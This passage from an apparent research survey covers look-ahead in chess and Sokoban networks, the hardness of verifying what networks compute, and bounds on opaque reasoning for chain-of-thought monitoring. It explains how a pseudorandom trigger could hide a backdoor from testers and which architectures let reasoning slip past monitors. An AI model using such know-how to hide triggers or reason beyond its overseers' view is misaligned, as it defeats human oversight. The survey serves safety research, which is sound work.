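This is good evidence that the network looks ahead along one line of play in positions selected to require it. In 83 per cent of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares different lines. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports evidence that the network considers several lines and processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead, although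 this varies greatly between positions.

Look-ahead does not always determine the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) applied Jenner and colleagues' tests to puzzles it describes as "forgotten", to find out whether look-ahead fails on them or works normally but is overridden. It concludes that learned priors override look-ahead.

### Plans in a Sokoban agent

Researchers have observed plans forming inside a recurrent network that plays Sokoban. Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced the network in 2019. It plays well, although it has no built-in model of the game and learns only from rewards. Its three layers run three times before each move, which gives nine layers of serial computation. The network stores a set of numbers for every square of the board and carries them over to the next move.

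Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, require a planning agent to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. They trained probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Probes that read the network's activations for a single square did far better than probes that read the board. Together, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. Some routes grew from both ends at once, and the agent replaced others that turned out to be blocked.

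To test whether the agent acts on these routes, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route to the same goal. They added vectors from the probes to the network's state, marking the short route as "never" and the first square of the long route with the right direction. The table shows how often (in per cent) the agent then solved the level by the long route. The "random" columns are for vectors from untrained probes.

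| Layer changed | Agent's own route | Random | Route of a box | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The plans also improved when the agent had more time to compute. When Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five steps at the start of a level, its layers ran 15 more times, and the probes predicted its later moves more accurately. During training, the agent's ability to benefit from these extra steps appeared together with its representation of the plan.

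Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own 1.29-million-parameter network of this design. A probe could predict its box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90 per cent accuracy. Six thinking steps raised the share of levels solved by 4.7 per cent, mainly by preventing the agent from pushing a box onto a target too early. Levels with longer solutions benefited more, but beyond 16 thinking steps performance declined slightly.

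The agent often took extra time to compute. It had learned to use wasted moves for this, since each move gives it another nine layers of serial computation. Early in a level it sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, even though every step carries a 0.1-point penalty. Its plan was worse than usual when it began a circle and improved faster than usual while it walked. Forcing it to wait for six steps removed about three quarters of the early circles. When Taufeeque and colleagues trained versions with a smaller penalty for pausing than for moving, pauses replaced many of the circles.

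### How the Sokoban network builds a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced the plan to individual numbers and weights. At each square, certain numbers represent "a box here will go right", and others represent the remaining directions. Suppose a box stands at the left end of a corridor and a target at the right end. Some weights copy a high value for "right" to the next square to the right, which extends the route forwards from the box. Others copy it to the left, which extends the route backwards from the target. A wall in the way produces a negative value, which spreads back along the route and erases it, so another direction can replace it. Where two directions are active at the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains. When the researchers removed the weights between two directions, both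 routes stayed active.

This mechanism has a counterpart for every requirement of a search, though the one for the model of outcomes is only partial. It also explains why thinking steps help, since a route grows by only a few squares each time the layers run. Erasing what the 59 sets of numbers for routes had stored from earlier steps lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 sets.

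Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer, with an internal planning process and a learned measure of value. That measure differs from the training reward, which falls with every step, because the stored values do not reflect a route's length. The agent usually takes the shorter of two routes because that route connects box and target first, and the researchers used this to make the agent take the longer route.

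In 2024, by contrast, they had concluded with low confidence that the network does not search. They defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the plan with the highest value, and they found no representation of such values. The later study found that the network represents competing routes and chooses between them by comparing levels of activity at a square, but these levels correspond only loosely to the total reward of a complete plan. The network plans by any reasonable standard, but whether it also searches depends on how explicit the evaluation has to be.

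### Planning in language models

Researchers can't map a language model's plan onto a board, as they can with a plan in a board game. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes between information about later text that a probe can read and information that changes the text when researchers alter it, and only the second kind shows that the model uses a plan.

The best-known example is rhyme. According to *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues showed in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku stores candidate rhyme words well before it writes them, and that removing this information destroys the rhyme. In a programming example from the same paper, a model writes a function that forms the largest possible number from some digits. A feature for "sort" is active before the model writes the sorting code. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the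 model began a different solution without sorting.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, use a stricter definition of a plan, which must both cause a later word and shape the text that leads up to it. For example, a model that is going to write "accountant" must first write "an" rather than "a". They found that this ability grows with size in Qwen-3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In rhyming couplets, the models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

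How far ahead a model plans also depends on its task. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), models trained on an artificial grammar prepared mainly for the next few tokens, while models trained to find paths carried information about later decisions for longer.

In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for plans in the chain of thought. They trained probes on 12 kinds of task to predict the final answer, the length of the reasoning and the next eight tokens from a model's vectors. One task was parity, which the models solved by counting in writing. The table gives the probability that the probes assigned to the correct answer, where guessing would give 0.5.

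| Progress of the written count | Qwen3-32B | Qwen2.5-7B, trained on these tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Two digits left | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| One digit left | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| All digits counted | 0.94 | 0.97 |

Theory and earlier experiments give reason to expect that a model cannot predict the answer at the start of a long count, because it would have to compute parity in a single pass. With one digit left, however, it would only have to look up that digit and update the count, which is easy in a single pass. Its failure at that point is therefore due to what it learned to do, not to limited expressivity.

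On general-knowledge questions, the probes often found a hint of the answer within the first few tokens. This hint was less accurate than the answers the same model gave when it had to respond immediately, so Xu and colleagues regard it as a rough impression and not the result of planned reasoning. The probes could also predict reasoning length for parity, but that depends mostly on input length. They predicted reasoning length poorly on a task about rings of points, where it depends on the path between two points.

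Xu and colleagues conclude that language models are short-sighted planners. Their results show this more clearly for planning an answer than for planning a method. On parity, a model may have settled on going through the digits one by one without any information about the result, and the probes could predict the wording further ahead than on most tasks.

### Search or learned heuristics

All of these networks might instead rely on a large collection of learned patterns. For example, Leela's network could have learned the pattern "sacrifice the knight on g6 when a rook can reach h4". It would probably represent part of that pattern at h4, so a probe could read the rook move there, and patching that square would disrupt the choice of the knight move. The heads that follow the moves of particular pieces are evidence against this explanation, because they work across many positions. But the patching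 experiments mostly show that damaging information about the future makes the correct move less likely, and they do not show that inserting a different future makes the network choose the first move that suits it.

Swapping the predicted outcomes of two candidate moves inside the network would help separate the two readings. A search should then switch its preference to the other move, whereas a stored pattern should stop working. The interventions in Sokoban come closer to this test, since the agent then completed a different route.

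Unfamiliar problems provide another test, because a search should still work where no stored pattern fits. Bush and colleagues found that their agent changed its plans when walls appeared or disappeared in the middle of a level, which never happens in training. Taufeeque and colleagues trained their agent on 10 by 10 boards. It could solve a 40 by 40 level once they made the weights that extend routes 1.4 times as strong. Without this change, an earlier version adapted to larger boards solved simple zigzag levels of up to 15 by 15 squares but failed at 16 by 16 and above, however many thinking steps it had. A general search with enough time would solve such levels, so the learned method works only over a limited distance.

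One could also vary the number of serial steps. If a network works through consequences, problems that require more dependent predictions should need more layers or thinking steps, whereas a network that relies on fixed patterns should gain little from extra steps. Extra thinking steps help in Sokoban, which supports the first reading, but they would also help a network that repeatedly applies heuristics to improve a single plan.

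Such a network would lie between the two readings, and most practical search programs also use heuristics to decide which moves to examine. For safety, whether the system uses search matters less than whether it has a goal that it pursues by new means in new situations. Researchers could test this by changing the representation of the goal and checking whether the whole plan changes to match. Hubinger and colleagues noted that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a coherent objective. Evidence that a network uses heuristics therefore does not rule out the danger that led them to focus on search.

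## How hard it is to determine what a given network computes

Expressivity theorems cover every setting of a network's weights, but an assessor examines one particular setting. An assessor with access to the weights can run the network on any input and inspect every intermediate value. Even so, several natural questions about the network are intractable in the worst case.

### Checking a property over all inputs

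Many safety requirements say that no input in some range may lead to a certain output. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, argued that for ReLU networks, deciding whether a violating input exists is NP-complete. Their proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle is a list of conditions, each with up to three alternatives, and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false values meets them all. For example:

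- A or B
- not A, or B, or not C
- not B, or C, or D

The network receives 1 for each true variable and 0 for each false one, and computes "not A" as 1 − A. For each condition, it adds up the values of the alternatives to get a sum s, then computes 1 − ReLU(1 − s). This is 1 if at least one alternative holds and 0 if none does. The output is the number of conditions met:

| A, B, C, D | First condition | Second condition | Third condition | Output |
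|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

A fast method for deciding whether such a network can ever output the full number of conditions would therefore solve the puzzle.

A network also accepts fractions, however. If every input is 1/2, each of these conditions counts as met, whether or not the puzzle has a solution. Katz and colleagues added units to exclude fractions, but Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, showed that these units let through every value between 0 and 1. They repaired the proof with units that compute

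ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½

which is 0 only if x is 0 or 1. The problem remains NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output. According to the journal version, Sälzer and Lange's *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), it is also NP-hard if the weights and constants can take only three values: one negative, zero and one positive.

The difficulty comes from the ReLU units, each of which either outputs 0 or passes on its input unchanged. Once each unit is fixed in one of these two states, the network is linear, and a standard method can find an input that violates the property being checked, or rule one out, in polynomial time. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The Reluplex program avoids checking most of them. As *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) explains, it first solves the linear part of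 the problem and derives bounds on each unit's input, which often show that the unit can only be in one state.

Katz and colleagues used the program to verify properties of 45 networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, each with 300 ReLU units. They also checked whether small changes to an input could change a network's advice. Ruling this out for one input took 6 seconds when the changes were at most 0.01 and about four hours when they were at most 0.1. They could prove a similar property for all inputs at once, but only on small networks.

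### Transformers and texts of any length

For transformers, the corresponding question is whether the network accepts any text. A text can have any length, so one can't try them all. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) proved in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* that the question is undecidable for some encoders, meaning no algorithm answers it correctly in every case. These encoders use a form of hard attention, and their position vectors contain the position i and the sum 0 + 1 + … + i. The question remains undecidable with logarithmic precision.

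A single pass at logarithmic precision can solve only problems in TC0, but that is enough to check a computation that the text already contains. A text can record every step of a Turing machine, and attention can compare each part of the record with the part before it in parallel. If the transformer accepts the complete and correct records and nothing else, it accepts some text exactly when the machine eventually stops, and no algorithm can decide that for every machine.

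The problem becomes decidable if the text has a maximum length or if every number has a fixed number of bits, but it remains hard:

| Transformer | Difficulty of deciding whether it accepts any text |
|---|---|
| Hard attention, unlimited or logarithmic precision | Undecidable |
| The same, texts of at most n tokens | NP-complete, measuring running time against n |
| Encoder with a fixed number of bits per number | Decidable, but NEXPTIME-hard |
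| Unique hard attention that can select the latest match | EXPSPACE-complete |

NEXPTIME contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time, and EXPSPACE contains those it can solve with an exponential amount of memory. EXPSPACE is provably larger than P, so the intractability in the last row does not depend on a conjecture. That result comes from *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025), which explains that it also holds with a fixed number of bits and shows that deciding whether two transformers accept the same texts is equally hard.

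The proof uses texts that describe a wall of square tiles, row by row, where neighbouring tiles must match. Each row has 2ᴺ tiles, each labelled with its column number in binary. The transformer uses attention to find the latest earlier tile with the same column number, which is the neighbouring tile in the previous row, and checks that the two match. Rows of tiles can represent successive states of a computer's memory, so a transformer whose size is polynomial in N can check a computation that uses 2ᴺ memory cells. If attention can select only the earliest match, the problem's complexity drops to NEXPTIME.

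For some of these transformers, the shortest accepted text has at least 2^(2ⁿ) symbols, although the network's size is only polynomial in n. For n = 10, this is about 10³⁰⁸ symbols, so neither testers nor users would ever see such a network accept a text. The NP-complete version is therefore more relevant to a deployed model with a limited context. Trying every text is still impossible, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context of 256,000 tokens allow 10^1,280,000 texts.

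### Functions that look random

An assessor can also test a sample of inputs. If a network makes no mistakes on 10,000 randomly chosen inputs, then with 95 per cent confidence its error rate on inputs drawn the same way is below about 0.03 per cent. But this does not show what the network does on rare inputs, or on inputs chosen to make it fail.

Cryptography provides functions for which tests reveal almost nothing about untested inputs. A pseudorandom function is easy to compute with a secret key. Without the key, no polynomial-time observer can distinguish it from a function with random outputs, even by choosing inputs and looking at the results. Moni Naor and Omer Reingold constructed such functions from simple arithmetic. In one version, the key is a list of numbers a₀, a₁, …, aₙ, and the output for the bits x₁, …, xₙ is

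f(x) = g^e mod p, where e is the product of a₀ and every aᵢ for which xᵢ = 1

Here p is a prime number and g is a suitable fixed number. With p = 23, g = 2 and the key 4, 3, 5, 7, the input 101 gives 2⁸⁴ mod 23 = 13, while 111 gives 2⁴²⁰ mod 23 = 4. In practice the numbers have hundreds of digits. The circuit stores some powers of g in advance, so it only has to multiply lists of numbers. TC0 circuits can do this with the method they use for division.

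*The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) reports that Naor and Reingold proved that majority circuits of depth 5 can compute pseudorandom functions if factoring certain large numbers takes more than polynomial time. Two ReLU units can replace a threshold gate, so ReLU networks with five hidden layers can also compute these functions, which means that a shallow network is not necessarily simple.

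A pseudorandom function f could hide a trigger in a network. Suppose the network behaves normally unless the first 100 bits of f(x) are all 0. If f were truly random, each test would have a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of finding such an input. A tester who could find one efficiently could therefore distinguish f from a random function, which would contradict the assumption that f is pseudorandom. This argument covers only testers who see just inputs and outputs. Someone who inspects the weights might recognise the mechanism, because the weights contain the key.

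### Hardness of learning

Pseudorandom functions also limit training, since training examples are just inputs with their outputs. A learner that could predict new outputs noticeably better than by guessing could distinguish the function from a random one. So no polynomial-time training method can learn all functions in TC0, even if it chooses its own examples. Functions in AC0 are easier to learn. A method from 1993 learns them from random examples in only slightly more than polynomial time.

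Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant obtained related results from public-key encryption, where anyone can encrypt a message but only the owner of a secret key can decrypt it. A learner could encrypt any number of messages and train on the pairs of encrypted and original messages. If it then learned to decrypt new messages, it would have broken the encryption.

Blum and Rivest's theorem about three threshold gates does not rule out fitting the same examples with a larger network. Kearns and Valiant's approach avoids this limitation because it applies to every efficient learner, whatever kind of network or program the learner produces. Conversely, *Conspiracies between Learning Algorithms, Circuit Lower Bounds and Pseudorandomness* (2016) shows that if a typical class of circuits is hard to learn, it contains pseudorandom functions.

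Naor and Reingold relied on assumptions about factoring and powers that quantum computers could break. In the preprint *Information Loss Is All You Need*, Qian (2026) claims to have constructed a somewhat weaker kind of pseudorandom function in TC0, secure for randomly chosen inputs, from lattice problems believed to resist quantum computers. Qian also claims that even quantum computers cannot efficiently learn ReLU networks with two hidden layers from noiseless random examples. Both claims need independent checking. A computer-verified proof covers one theorem, under an assumption about the running time of one component. AI generated the code for this proof, and Qian did not check whether the construction in the code matches the one in the preprint.

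These results make it unlikely that a network would learn a pseudorandom function with an unknown key from ordinary training on examples, but someone who knows the key could still write such a function into the weights.

### Finding the responsible part of a network

An assessor may also want to know which part of a network produces a certain behaviour. Interpretability researchers call such a part a circuit, but it is a subset of a trained network's components and not a Boolean circuit, so "subnetwork" is clearer. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, classified many versions of this search in feed-forward networks. The table shows some of their results for behaviour on given inputs:

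| Task | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Find at most u neurons that produce the network's output on their own | NP-complete |
| Find at most u neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete |
| Find at most k neurons that transfer another input's output when one copies their values | NP-complete |
| Check that removing any k neurons or fewer from a set H leaves the output unchanged | coNP-complete, but feasible if H is small |
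| Find neurons that are active on one list of inputs and inactive on another | Polynomial time |
| Find a sufficient subnetwork and one neuron that it cannot do without | Polynomial time |

A problem is coNP-complete if finding a counterexample is NP-complete. The first task remains hard in shallow networks, and Adolfi and colleagues also ruled out several kinds of efficient approximation. It becomes harder if the subnetwork must match the full network on every possible input, because then even checking a proposed answer means verifying that the two match on all inputs.

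The last task is feasible because it requires much less. If one removes the neurons one at a time in any fixed order, some removal must break the behaviour, because the full network gives the right output and the empty one does not. A binary search over that order finds such a removal in about 20 tests for a million neurons. The subnetwork just before that removal is sufficient and contains at least one essential neuron, but it may also contain many superfluous ones.

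Removing components one at a time until no single one can be removed without breaking the behaviour does not guarantee the smallest subnetwork. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives the example of a network that outputs x₂ by taking the exclusive-or of six components. The first four compute x₂, x₁, x₁ again, and the exclusive-or of x₁ and x₂. The first three are enough to output x₂, and removing any one of them breaks the behaviour, but removing the second and third together leaves the first, which outputs x₂ alone. The second and fourth together also output x₂. An assessor who finds one explanation of a behaviour may have missed a simpler one, or a second part of the network that could produce the same behaviour if someone removed the first.

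### Trained networks and the worst case

The main objection to these results is that trained networks may be much easier to analyse than the networks in the proofs, which encode logic puzzles or enormous counters. Ordinary training may never produce anything like them. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for classes of transformers that cannot encode such counters and are therefore easier to verify. The aircraft networks support the objection, since Reluplex had to consider both states for only a fraction of their 300 units. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks could have structure that makes them easier to interpret, but they think the available evidence is against this.

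Hadad and colleagues' experiments provide some support for both sides. On small image-recognition networks, they compared two ways of checking a subnetwork while removing components. One compares its outputs with the full network's on sampled images. The other proves that the outputs stay close for every small change to those images. "Robust" in the table means that this closeness holds over the whole range of changes:

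| Images | Robust subnetworks, sampling | Average time, sampling | Average time, proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 2,971 s |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 612 s |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 991 s |
| Views from an aircraft (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 180 s |

The subnetworks found using proofs were all robust and only slightly larger than those found by sampling. In some further runs, removing components one at a time gave a subnetwork of the smallest possible size, so trained networks of the size tested are far from the worst case. But the proofs took thousands of times as long as sampling, and most subnetworks found by sampling did not match the full network even on slightly altered images.

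Neither result shows what happens in a large language model. Hadad and colleagues say current verification techniques are limited for state-of-the-art models, and Bergsträßer and colleagues consider practical verification of transformers largely out of reach.

Researchers studying language models therefore seek evidence weaker than proof. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method for estimating the connections between a model's neurons, using computation that grows roughly with the square of the number of locations examined. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can solve the NP-complete tasks in every case. The studies of planning in chess and Sokoban networks likewise tested particular components on selected inputs. Such experiments can show that a component affects a behaviour, but they cannot rule out that the network behaves differently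 on other inputs.

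## Bounding and measuring reasoning that is not written out, 2023 to 2026

It may be possible to limit how much a large language model can compute before it produces something people can read, even though nobody can yet prove what it will do on every input. Chain-of-thought monitoring, in which an automated monitor reads the model's written reasoning and flags signs of misbehaviour, relies on such a limit. Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models' written explanations can leave out what influenced their answers. A monitor is more reliable if the task is too long for the model to solve without written steps.

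### Why long reasoning should pass through text

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, distinguished two reasons why a model may reason in writing. It may merely tend to do so, in which case later training could remove the habit, or it may be unable to complete the task otherwise. Their argument that some tasks make writing necessary has four premises:

1. In a transformer, a result from a late layer can return to an early layer only as a written token.
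2. Some tasks need a chain of dependent operations that does not fit into one pass.
3. The tasks that pose the most severe risks are among them.
4. People can understand the text through which the chain passes.

The premise about layers follows from the design of an ordinary transformer. It fails for Coconut, which feeds vectors back in place of words, and partly fails for looped transformers. Korbak and colleagues name both designs as threats to monitoring.

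Establishing whether a task fits into one pass is harder, because a task that seems to need a long chain of steps may have a shortcut that needs only a few layers. For example, an idealised transformer can compose a million permutations in about 20 layers by repeatedly combining adjacent pairs. When no shortcut is known, the claim that none exists usually rests on a conjecture. The range of tasks that fit into one pass also changes whenever developers build deeper models.

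Korbak and colleagues say it is an open question whether severe risk is linked to long reasoning. They think the link is likely for harms that require planning ahead and avoiding detection, but not for every dangerous action, especially once people routinely trust AI systems with high-stakes tasks. The complexity theorems on planning give only limited support for such a link, because they are about finding perfect plans for every instance, and a plan can be harmful without being perfect.

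We can expect models to write readable text because they learn to write by imitating people, and so tend to use words with their ordinary meanings. Training that rewards only correct final answers may gradually weaken this tendency. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes to track two properties with an inexpensive prompt to another language model. Legibility is whether a person can follow the written reasoning, and coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. The paper also cites an earlier finding that sufficiently difficult tasks force models to reveal their reasoning.

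Even if all four premises hold, they imply only that some of the reasoning appears in the text. The part a monitor would flag may be short enough to fit into a single pass, while the long, harmless part is written out. Korbak and colleagues make this point and warn against a false sense of safety where a task does not require written steps.

### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, replaced the vague phrase "too long for one pass" with a number. They treat the whole system, including every pass that produces a token, as one large circuit, and mark the points that people can read, such as the input and each written token. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation from readable points to another readable point with no other readable point in between.

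Counting layers would be simpler, but it is unclear what counts as one layer in an unfamiliar design. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead count elementary operations. A gate may combine two numbers by addition, multiplication or taking the larger or smaller one. It may also apply any function to a single number, as long as the function consists of smooth pieces, as ReLU does. Adding up n numbers takes log₂ n levels, rounded up, because the gates can add pairs at the same time. The depth of a function is then

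depth(f) = minimum, over all circuits of polynomial size that compute f, of the longest path in the circuit

The size limit excludes lookup tables, which would give every function a shallow circuit of exponential size.

Their worked example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four ReLU units each, and one output:

| Part of the network | Multiplying by weights | Adding up | ReLU | Depth |
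|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | | | | 9 |

The depth of 9 is only an upper bound. A ReLU network with a single input computes a function made of finitely many straight pieces. The definition allows one gate to compute any such function, so the true depth of this network is 1. Finding the shallowest equivalent circuit for a large network is probably intractable, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead calculate the depth of the circuit implied by the network's design.

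They did this by hand for Google's Gemma 3 models, where T is the number of tokens:

| Model | Upper bound | At the maximum text length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

Doubling the length of the text adds only 8 to 20 steps. Nearly all the depth comes from the number of layers and the long sums inside each layer. The researchers' published program does the calculation in seconds, but its results are about 28 per cent higher because it misses some ways of combining operations.

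In September 2026, Redwood Research's *an operationalization of opaque serial depth* gave a bound of just 1,954 for the smallest of these models. The model was the same, but Redwood's gates can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers. One such gate can multiply two inputs by fixed weights, add the results and apply ReLU, which takes three steps in the other count. Of the model's 26 layers, 22 attend to at most 512 tokens and have a depth of 73 each. The other four attend to the whole text and have a depth of 79, and producing the output token adds 32:

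22 × 73 + 4 × 79 + 32 = 1,954

Depths are therefore comparable only if the same method produced them. For a standard transformer with L layers, width d and a text of T tokens, Redwood Research gives the approximation

L · (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ T⌉ + 17)

With 100 layers, a width of 8,192 and a million tokens, the depth comes to 8,900. Doubling the number of tokens adds 100 and doubling the width adds 400, whereas doubling the number of layers doubles the depth.

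### How the bound depends on the design

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also derived how the bound grows for other designs. The table evaluates their formulas, without constant factors, for L = 50 layers, width D = 4,096 and T = 16,384 tokens. For reasoning in vectors, it also assumes C = 1,000 vectors.

| Design | Growth of the bound | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer that writes text | L (log T + log D) | 1,300 |
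| Recurrent network | (L + T) log D | about 197,000 |
| Reasoning in vectors | C · L (log T + log D) | 1,300,000 |
| Persistent memory that people cannot read | No bound from L, T and D | (none) |
| Text diffusion | The depth of one round of revision | 1,300 |

A text diffusion model drafts a whole passage at once and revises it in rounds. The bound on its unwritten reasoning stays low only if every intermediate draft counts as readable. A model with an unreadable memory has no such bound, because it can read an item, process it further and store the result again each time it runs.

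The formula for recurrent networks assumes that the updates must run one after another. This assumption doesn't hold for linear designs such as Mamba and DeltaNet, because a parallel machine can merge their updates, so Redwood Research assigns them only moderately more depth than a transformer. A looped transformer that repeats its entire pass k times has k times the depth of a single pass.

Among open models that reason in text, Redwood Research found none with a depth above 17,000. Their depth grew roughly as the fourth root of the number of parameters active for each token. If training compute keeps growing fivefold per year and developers keep to current scaling rules, depth would grow about 22% per year, doubling every three to four years. Switching to reasoning in vectors could multiply depth by 1,000 at once. The measure clearly separates models that reason in text from those that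 reason in vectors, even if each bound is loose.

The bound is less informative about smaller differences. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that mixture-of-experts models, which activate only some of their feed-forward networks for each token, probably have less depth than ordinary ones. Their program gave 4,096 for a mixture with 11 billion active parameters and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, a ratio of 2.75. But the mixture has 28 layers and Gemma has 48, which alone accounts for a factor of 1.7. They also evaluated the mixture at 512 tokens and Gemma at its maximum of 131,072, but by the formula above, shortening Gemma's text to 512 tokens would lower its bound by only 128. The rest of the gap comes from differences within the layers that the comparison does not separate. Experts run in parallel, so adding more of them need not add depth, but a developer could still build a mixture with 48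 layers.

A bound can be misleading, as it is for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each of the model's 61 layers performs two repeated normalisations of about 100 steps each, which together add 12,200 steps to the longest path. Each normalisation takes only 16 numbers as input and has no learned weights, so it could hardly carry any reasoning. Redwood Research calls this a flaw in its own definition. Without the normalisations, the longest remaining path is 25 per cent shorter.

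### What counts as readable

The choice of which points count as readable affects the result more than any detail of the counting. If Gemma 3 1B wrote 1,000 tokens in a code that nobody understood, its bound would rise from 4,490 to about 4.5 million. Brown-Cohen and colleagues offer two ways to decide whether a point is readable. The first is to test whether people, or language models standing in for them, can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the point's content. The second is to ask whether training mainly taught the model to imitate human writing there or rewarded something else. They acknowledge that both involve judgement.

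Redwood Research chose rules that an assessor can apply before training begins. A point in the computation counts as readable if the model first learned to produce human-understandable material there, such as text or code, and developers have not since added new kinds of output or changed what the tokens encode. Training must also not backpropagate errors through the output at that point, which Coconut's training does. Tokens invented for reasoning, as in *Thinking Without Words*, therefore count as opaque, as do diffusion models that pass on vectors alongside their drafts.

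Under these rules, a chain of thought counts as readable even if ordinary training has turned it into gibberish. Redwood accepts this because it wants to measure architecture, which developers can know in advance. A low depth shows that long reasoning must pass through tokens that once had ordinary meanings, but someone still has to check whether the tokens have kept those meanings.

It is also unclear how low a depth must be to matter. Fabien Roger, a researcher at Anthropic, had proposed that an AI system relies mainly on text if every path of more than 100,000 serial operations passes through text. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* cites his estimate that one pass of GPT-3 takes about 400 operations, which would permit 250 loops. But by Redwood's formula, GPT-3's 96 layers have a depth of about 8,000, so the same threshold would permit only 12 loops.

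Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute doubts that such limits help at all. Experts on circuit complexity told him that bounding a circuit's depth yields significant guarantees only if the bound is very low. Mathematicians have not proved that any explicit yes-or-no function lies outside TC0, where the depth is constant, so they can prove very little about what a circuit with a depth in the hundreds or thousands cannot compute. Researchers can still use depth to compare two systems.

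### Horizons and hops

Experiments can show whether a trained model does what its depth suggests is possible. One approach adapts the time horizon, a measure introduced by the evaluation organisation METR. A model's 50 per cent horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes half the time. In December 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes on mathematics problems when it had to answer immediately.

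Greenblatt had Opus 4.5 estimate how long each problem would take a typical contestant in a school mathematics competition, and did not time any people. If all these estimates were twice too high, the true horizon would be half as long, but comparisons between models would barely change. Errors that grow with difficulty would also distort the apparent rate of progress. Human minutes also don't measure how many serial steps a network needs, because a network can do in parallel much of a sum that a person works through one digit at a time.

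Questions with several hops test serial steps more directly. To name the element whose atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death, a model must recall that he died at 86 before it can identify radon. In Greenblatt's tests without written reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60 per cent of two-hop questions and 34 per cent of three-hop questions, while Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 31 and 7 per cent. No model did much better than chance on four-hop questions. Opus 4 did better than the newer Opus 4.5, so ability on these questions does not always rise with general capability.

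A model can answer correctly without taking every hop, since the two ends of the chain may have appeared together in its training data, or it may have guessed from a small set of plausible answers. It can also answer wrongly despite having enough layers, because it can use a fact only if that fact is stored in a layer that runs after the preceding hop is complete.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

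In early September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI's forthcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, used recurrent depth, the technique used in looped transformers. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, the report compared OpenAI's approach to the looped language model of Geiping and colleagues and said that OpenAI was limiting the technique to keep the chain of thought legible.

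Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied within hours that the depth of the computation graph for the company's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He also considered chain-of-thought monitoring fragile and said it was getting worse, though for reasons unrelated to changes in architecture.

The blog Astral Codex Ten explains why depth matters more than looping itself. If a four-layer network runs its middle two layers three times, the data pass through layers 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 4, so the network is as deep as an ordinary one with eight layers. If looping only replaces layers that OpenAI would otherwise have added, it does not lengthen the stretches of unwritten computation that a monitor faces.

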